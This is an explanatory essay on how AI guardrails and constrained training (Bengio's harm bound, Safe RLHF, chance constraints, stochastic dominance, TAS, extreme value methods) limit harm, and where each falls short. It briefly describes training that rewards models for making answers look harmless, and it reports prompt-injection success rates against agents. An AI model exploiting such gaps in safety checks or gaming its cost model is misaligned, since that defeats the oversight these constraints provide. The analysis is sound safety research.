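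A very small tolerance would also need far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that keeping both kinds of classification error below a rate α takes at most A/αⁿ labelled examples, where A is a constant and n is the number of input dimensions. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten multiplies this bound by 10ⁿ. With ten dimensions, that is a factor of ten billion, and a chatbot's prompts have many more dimensions. The true requirement may be much lower, but the theorem gives no reason to expect very small tolerances to be practical.

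### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

A fixed set of labelled examples is of limited use to an AI agent in unfamiliar situations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They represent harm as an event that either happens (H = 1) or does not (H = 0).

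The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and each has a posterior probability, which is how plausible the theory is given the data so far. Averaging the theories' predictions is risky because the correct theory may give a high probability of harm when few others do. Using the theory that gives the highest probability of harm, regardless of its plausibility, would block almost every action.

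Bengio and colleagues choose the theory for which the posterior probability multiplied by the probability of harm is greatest. They call this theory cautious, and its probability of harm serves as the bound. Suppose there are only two theories:

| | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Theory 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

Theory 2 has the larger product, so the bound is 5%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the action. Averaging the two theories would have given 0.59%, and the guardrail would have allowed the action. If new evidence reduces theory 2's posterior probability to 1%, its product falls to 0.05%. Theory 1 then has the larger product, 0.099%, so the bound falls to 0.1% and the guardrail allows the action.

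Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proves that, after enough independent observations, the true probability of harm is no greater than the cautious theory's, provided the correct theory was among those considered from the start. The proof does not specify how many observations are enough. A second result covers observations that depend on one another, but holds only with a stated probability. The paper also reports that simulations agreed with the theoretical results in toy settings simple enough for exact calculation.

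The bound does not depend on what the harm is. Theory 2's 5% could refer to a broken vase or a war. Bengio and colleagues say their approach allows various definitions of harm as long as each is a yes-or-no event, so a developer could define H as an accident that kills more than a thousand people and set a very low threshold for it. The open problems that Bengio lists include excessive caution, the amount of computation needed and errors in the learned estimates, but not severity.

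The mathematics would allow the guardrail to account for the size of losses. The lemma behind the bound for independent observations applies to any bounded quantity that is never negative. This includes the probability of harm and, if there is a largest possible loss, the expected loss with gains counted as zero. Suppose theory 1 predicts a 0.1% chance of losing $11,000 and theory 2, which is only 1% likely, predicts a 5% chance of losing $100 million. The guardrail that limits probability allows the action. One that limits expected loss would multiply each theory's expected loss by the probability that the theory is true, which gives about $11 for theory 1 and $50,000 for theory 2. It would therefore use theory 2 and block the action unless the company accepted an expected loss of $5 million. But this is an expectation constraint, so it would still allow enormous losses that were unlikely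 enough under every plausible theory.

Other probabilistic safeguards also classify outcomes only as harmful or not. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that watches an AI agent and raises an alert when the agent's estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Experts decide in advance which states are unsafe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. The method also produces examples of such answers, so a developer can at least read them and judge how bad they are.

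### A hundred actions at 1% each

A chatbot may answer millions of questions, and an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of a violation, at least one violation becomes likely over hundreds of actions, as with the purchasing agent's 100 plans.

| Number of actions | Expected violations | Chance of at least one | Tolerance per action that keeps this chance at 1% |
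|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Practically 100% | One in 100 million |

The constraint doesn't limit how severe any of these violations can be, so it doesn't limit the total harm. A constraint that accounts for severity can limit the average total. For example, if each of 100 actions met the purchasing company's $100 limit on the average excess, together they would exceed their limits by an average of at most $10,000.

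Failures are often not independent, particularly among copies of the same model. Someone who finds a prompt that makes one copy fail can use it on the others. In the extreme case, 100 copies that each have a 1% chance of failing either all fail or all succeed. The chance of any violation is then only 1%, but if one occurs, there are 100 at once. The expected number of violations is one, the same as if the copies failed independently, so a limit on each action's probability does not distinguish between the two cases.

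A guardrail works better if it takes account of what has already happened. If each action's true probability of harm, given everything that came before, is at most 1%, then the chance of any harm in 100 actions is at most about 63%, whether or not the failures are independent. After the first copy fails, the guardrail can also raise its estimate of the risk from the other copies and stop them, if somebody notices the failure in time.

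### Safe RLHF and its signed cost

Most constrained training of language models limits a cost instead of a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, people first choose which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Josef Dai and colleagues published a variant called Safe RLHF in 2024, in which people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The harm comparisons are used to train a second scoring model, the cost model. The language model is trained to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

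Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why the limit applies to an average. Ideally, every possible answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. That worst-case constraint is hard to impose on a neural network, so Dai and colleagues relaxed it to

E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

where c(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x. Many later methods have kept this form, including the one that Du and colleagues propose, which mainly saves memory.

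Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones, just as plan E's frequent gains offset its rare loss. Suppose every harmless answer costs −2 and every harmful one costs 8. The model satisfies the constraint if at most 20% of its answers are harmful. If it learns to write harmless answers that cost −4, up to a third of its answers can be harmful.

Training encourages this offsetting because the language model maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the weight given to harm. For an answer with a cost of −4, the penalty becomes a bonus of 4λ, so training rewards the model for making harmless answers look even more harmless. A developer can make the constraint stricter by lowering the limit below zero, or stop the offsetting altogether by counting negative costs as zero.

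### What a cost of 8 means

The cost model learns from comparisons, and its scale reflects this. Training assumes that the probability of people judging answer 1 more harmful than answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(c₁ − c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two answers. A difference in cost therefore corresponds to a level of agreement.

| Difference in cost | How often people judge the costlier answer more harmful |
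|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Almost everyone would say that an insult is more harmful than a polite reply, and that a working recipe for a nerve agent is more harmful than an insult. The two differences in cost could therefore be about the same, even though the recipe is vastly more harmful. A few polite replies might then offset the recipe in the average cost.

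Comparisons also cannot fix the zero point, because adding 5 to every cost leaves the differences between them unchanged. Dai and colleagues fixed it with yes-or-no labels, training the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. This part of the training treats the cost as the logarithm of the odds that an answer is harmful. A cost of 8 then means odds of about 3,000 to 1 that people would label the answer harmful, so it measures the classifier's confidence. An obvious insult could therefore score higher than a subtle piece of dangerous medical advice.

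The cost is therefore partly a ranking of harms by severity and partly a measure of confidence. Neither shows how much worse one harm is than another, which an average depends on. A limit on a probability needs only the ranking. Ignoring the size of failures is thus one advantage of the chance constraint here, because the cost model never learned those differences in severity.

Estimating the average more carefully does not solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses held-out data to calculate an upper bound on the model's expected harmfulness. The procedure returns no model if the bound is too high. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which describes how reliable the estimate is. A developer who is 95% confident that the average harmfulness is acceptable still does not know how many answers are harmful or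 how harmful the worst are.

### A chance constraint that works as an average

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) object in *Beyond Average Safety* that existing defences control only the average damage to safety, so the model can still become much less safe on a small group of prompts. They propose a chance constraint instead.

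The method starts with a set of prompts, each paired with an approved safe answer. For each pair, the degradation Δ is the fall in the model's log-probability of the approved answer. The constraint allows Δ to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the pairs.

The usual training methods cannot work with a score that jumps from 0 to 1, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − 0.1), 0), whose average must be at most 0.05. Buffered probability uses the same kind of ramp. In the main experiments β is 10, and the expression simplifies:

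1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) = 10Δ

The average of max(10Δ, 0) must therefore be at most 0.05, so the average degradation, counting improvements as zero, must be at most 0.005. The training limits an average, although the paper argues against averages. By Markov's inequality, this limit guarantees the original chance constraint, since 0.005/0.1 is 5%. It also improves on the usual average because gains on easy prompts cannot offset losses on difficult ones.

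The constraint limits the average degradation, so larger degradations count for more, but it can still permit an extreme case. Across the 5,000 safety examples that Entesari and Fazlyab use, the total degradation can reach 25. If all of it fell on one prompt, the approved answer would become about 70 billion times less likely.

The experiments train Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences, sort news articles by topic or solve school maths problems. Each model learns from 1,000 examples, half of which are harmful prompts and answers. Entesari and Fazlyab compare their method with seven earlier defences, test the models on 700 harmful prompts, and report that theirs consistently does best. The constraint holds only approximately in practice, because training estimates it from small random batches.

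Degradation is a poor measure of severity because it measures only how far the model has moved from one approved answer, not what the model writes instead. A model that still refuses, but in different words, can have the same degradation as one that explains how to build a bomb.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another alternative to the average is to compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base their method on first-order stochastic dominance. For every cost level x, the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed x:

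P(C_new > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x)

The dominance requirement amounts to a chance constraint at every possible cost limit, where the tolerance is how often the reference model exceeds that limit. Severity therefore continues to count however high the cost. If the reference model's cost exceeds 10 once in a thousand answers, the new model's cost may exceed 10 no more often than that, and the same rule applies at 20 and at 100. Dominance also depends only on the ranking of costs, which suits a cost model that has learned little about how far apart the costs are. But the standard is relative, so if the reference model gives catastrophic advice, the new model may give it just as often.

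Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so Chittepu and colleagues relax it. Imagine lining up each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and comparing them rank by rank. The method adds up the differences at the ranks where the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to be at least κ:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of the answers do not exceed.

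The sum leaves out the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for 99 answers in 100 and 10 for the last, while the new model's are −1 for 99 answers and 200 for the last. The sum is 0.99, so the new model passes if κ is 0.5, although its worst answer costs 20 times as much as the reference model's. A limit on the average cost could have excluded the new model, because the average rises from 0.1 to 1.01.

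The relaxed constraint is never stricter than requiring the average cost to be at least κ below the reference model's. The fall in average cost equals the differences in the new model's favour minus the differences against it, so the differences in its favour are at least as large as the fall. Any model that lowers the average by at least κ therefore passes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum does not by itself certify dominance. This weakness matters most for rare, severe answers, because the constraint does not push training to improve the ranks where the new model is already worse than the reference.

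They also propose giving more weight to the ranks with higher costs. A weighted average whose weights never fall as the cost rises is called a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst few per cent gives conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). A developer could use heavier tail weights for a medical assistant than for a general one. If the new model's costs are no higher at any rank, all such measures improve or stay the same. The relaxed constraint does not ensure this, because even within the worst 1% an improvement at one rank can satisfy it while a more extreme rank gets worse.

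Chittepu and colleagues trained and tested models on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and compared their method with Safe RLHF and with a model given only supervised fine-tuning. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests they had not used in training. They report more harmless answers on both datasets and helpfulness competitive with Safe RLHF's. Because the relaxed constraint does not guarantee a better tail, these results support the method more strongly than its theory does.

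*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still limits the ordinary average cost, as Safe RLHF does, but without retraining the language model. In one version, the model writes several answers and the system selects the one with the highest reward minus λ times the cost. A small set of prompts is enough to find λ, because the average cost falls steadily as λ rises. The method assumes that the cost has a maximum value, so the penalty for an answer also has a maximum, however much harm the answer could do.

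### A shared budget for an agent's steps

An agent that sends emails, searches files and runs programs can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a method that gives the whole series one budget for harm.

Each step an agent takes has a cost, and these costs add up. Before each step, TAS samples several possible results and scores them. It then calculates a spectral risk measure from the worst part of the sample, with the most weight on the highest costs, and accepts the step only if this measure is within the remaining budget. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 7, TAS rejects a step with a tail score of 4, which it would have accepted at the start. A fixed 1% limit on each action never tightens in this way, so the shared budget handles repeated actions better.

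The check can still miss rare disasters. If TAS drew 20 samples, it would miss a result with a 1% probability 82% of the time. Because the check uses a weighted average of bad results, one very bad result can still exceed the remaining budget.

Pan and colleagues test TAS against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. Direct attacks put them in the user's request, and indirect attacks hide them in material the agent reads while working. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. For comparison, it includes the best of several simple defences that rewrite or add to the prompt.

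| Model and type of attack | No defence | Best prompt-based defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 87.75% | 71.25% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, indirect | 45.5% | 34.5% | 13.95% |
| Qwen2 72B, direct | 94.5% | 56.2% | 48.35% |
| Qwen2 72B, indirect | 23.75% | 17.5% | 17.05% |

The improvement is large for Llama and small for Qwen under indirect attack. TAS did not make Llama less useful. Without an attack, the agent completed 58.25% of its tasks with TAS, 55.5% with no defence, and 61.75% with a simple instruction to ignore injected commands.

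However, an attack success rate counts every success equally, so these figures do not show whether the attacks that still succeed are less severe than the ones TAS stops. The stated aim of TAS is to suppress rare, severe failures, and failures at a rate of 43.5% are not rare.

The cost score is closer to real severity than Safe RLHF's because it takes into account what a step does. Fixed rules are based on the tool, its inputs, any personal information or secrets, and whether data would go to an outsider. A second scorer rates the step in the context of the task, and TAS combines the two. Even so, the score assesses risk, which can mix the likelihood of harm with its severity. A middling score could describe a likely nuisance or a remote chance of catastrophe. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a company's only customer database may also involve the same tool and very similar inputs.

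### Modelling extreme costs in simulated control

A designer can run a simulated robot through the same task many times and study the tail of the distribution of outcomes directly. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large observations.

Their method takes the average total cost of a run as a first boundary and collects the runs that exceed it. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this distribution, the probability that an excess is greater than x is

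(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. From the fitted curve, the method calculates a second, higher boundary that only a small share of runs should exceed, and requires this boundary to be at most the cost limit d.

Gao and colleagues find that the fitted curve follows the tail of the simulated costs better than a normal distribution does. Because extreme runs are rare, the training replays them more often than ordinary ones. It also reuses runs from earlier versions of the policy, with adjusted weights. Across several simulated environments, the researchers report far fewer violations during training than with competing methods, and similar task performance.

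The constraint is still a limit on value-at-risk. The method models extreme costs in detail and uses the model to decide which runs to replay, but the constraint uses only the modeled level that few runs exceed. Suppose two robots have the same second boundary, 20 above the first, and 2% of each robot's runs that pass the first boundary also pass the second. Both robots satisfy the constraint equally well. If one robot's excesses follow an exponential distribution, the limiting case as ξ approaches zero, its runs beyond the second boundary exceed it by about 5 on average. If the other robot's ξ is 0.9, its runs beyond that boundary exceed it by about 185 on average.

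The fitted distribution already contains the information needed to tell them apart. For ξ below 1, the average excess beyond a level u above the first boundary is

(σ + ξu)/(1 − ξ)

so a designer could limit the tail average without collecting any more data. The estimate would be fragile, though, because the average grows without bound as ξ approaches 1, and ξ depends on a small number of extreme runs.

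The designer also decides what one unit of cost means. If every collision has a cost of 1, a robot that brushes against a wall ten times has a higher cost than one that hits a person once at full speed. A better model of the tail of the cost distribution would not correct that.
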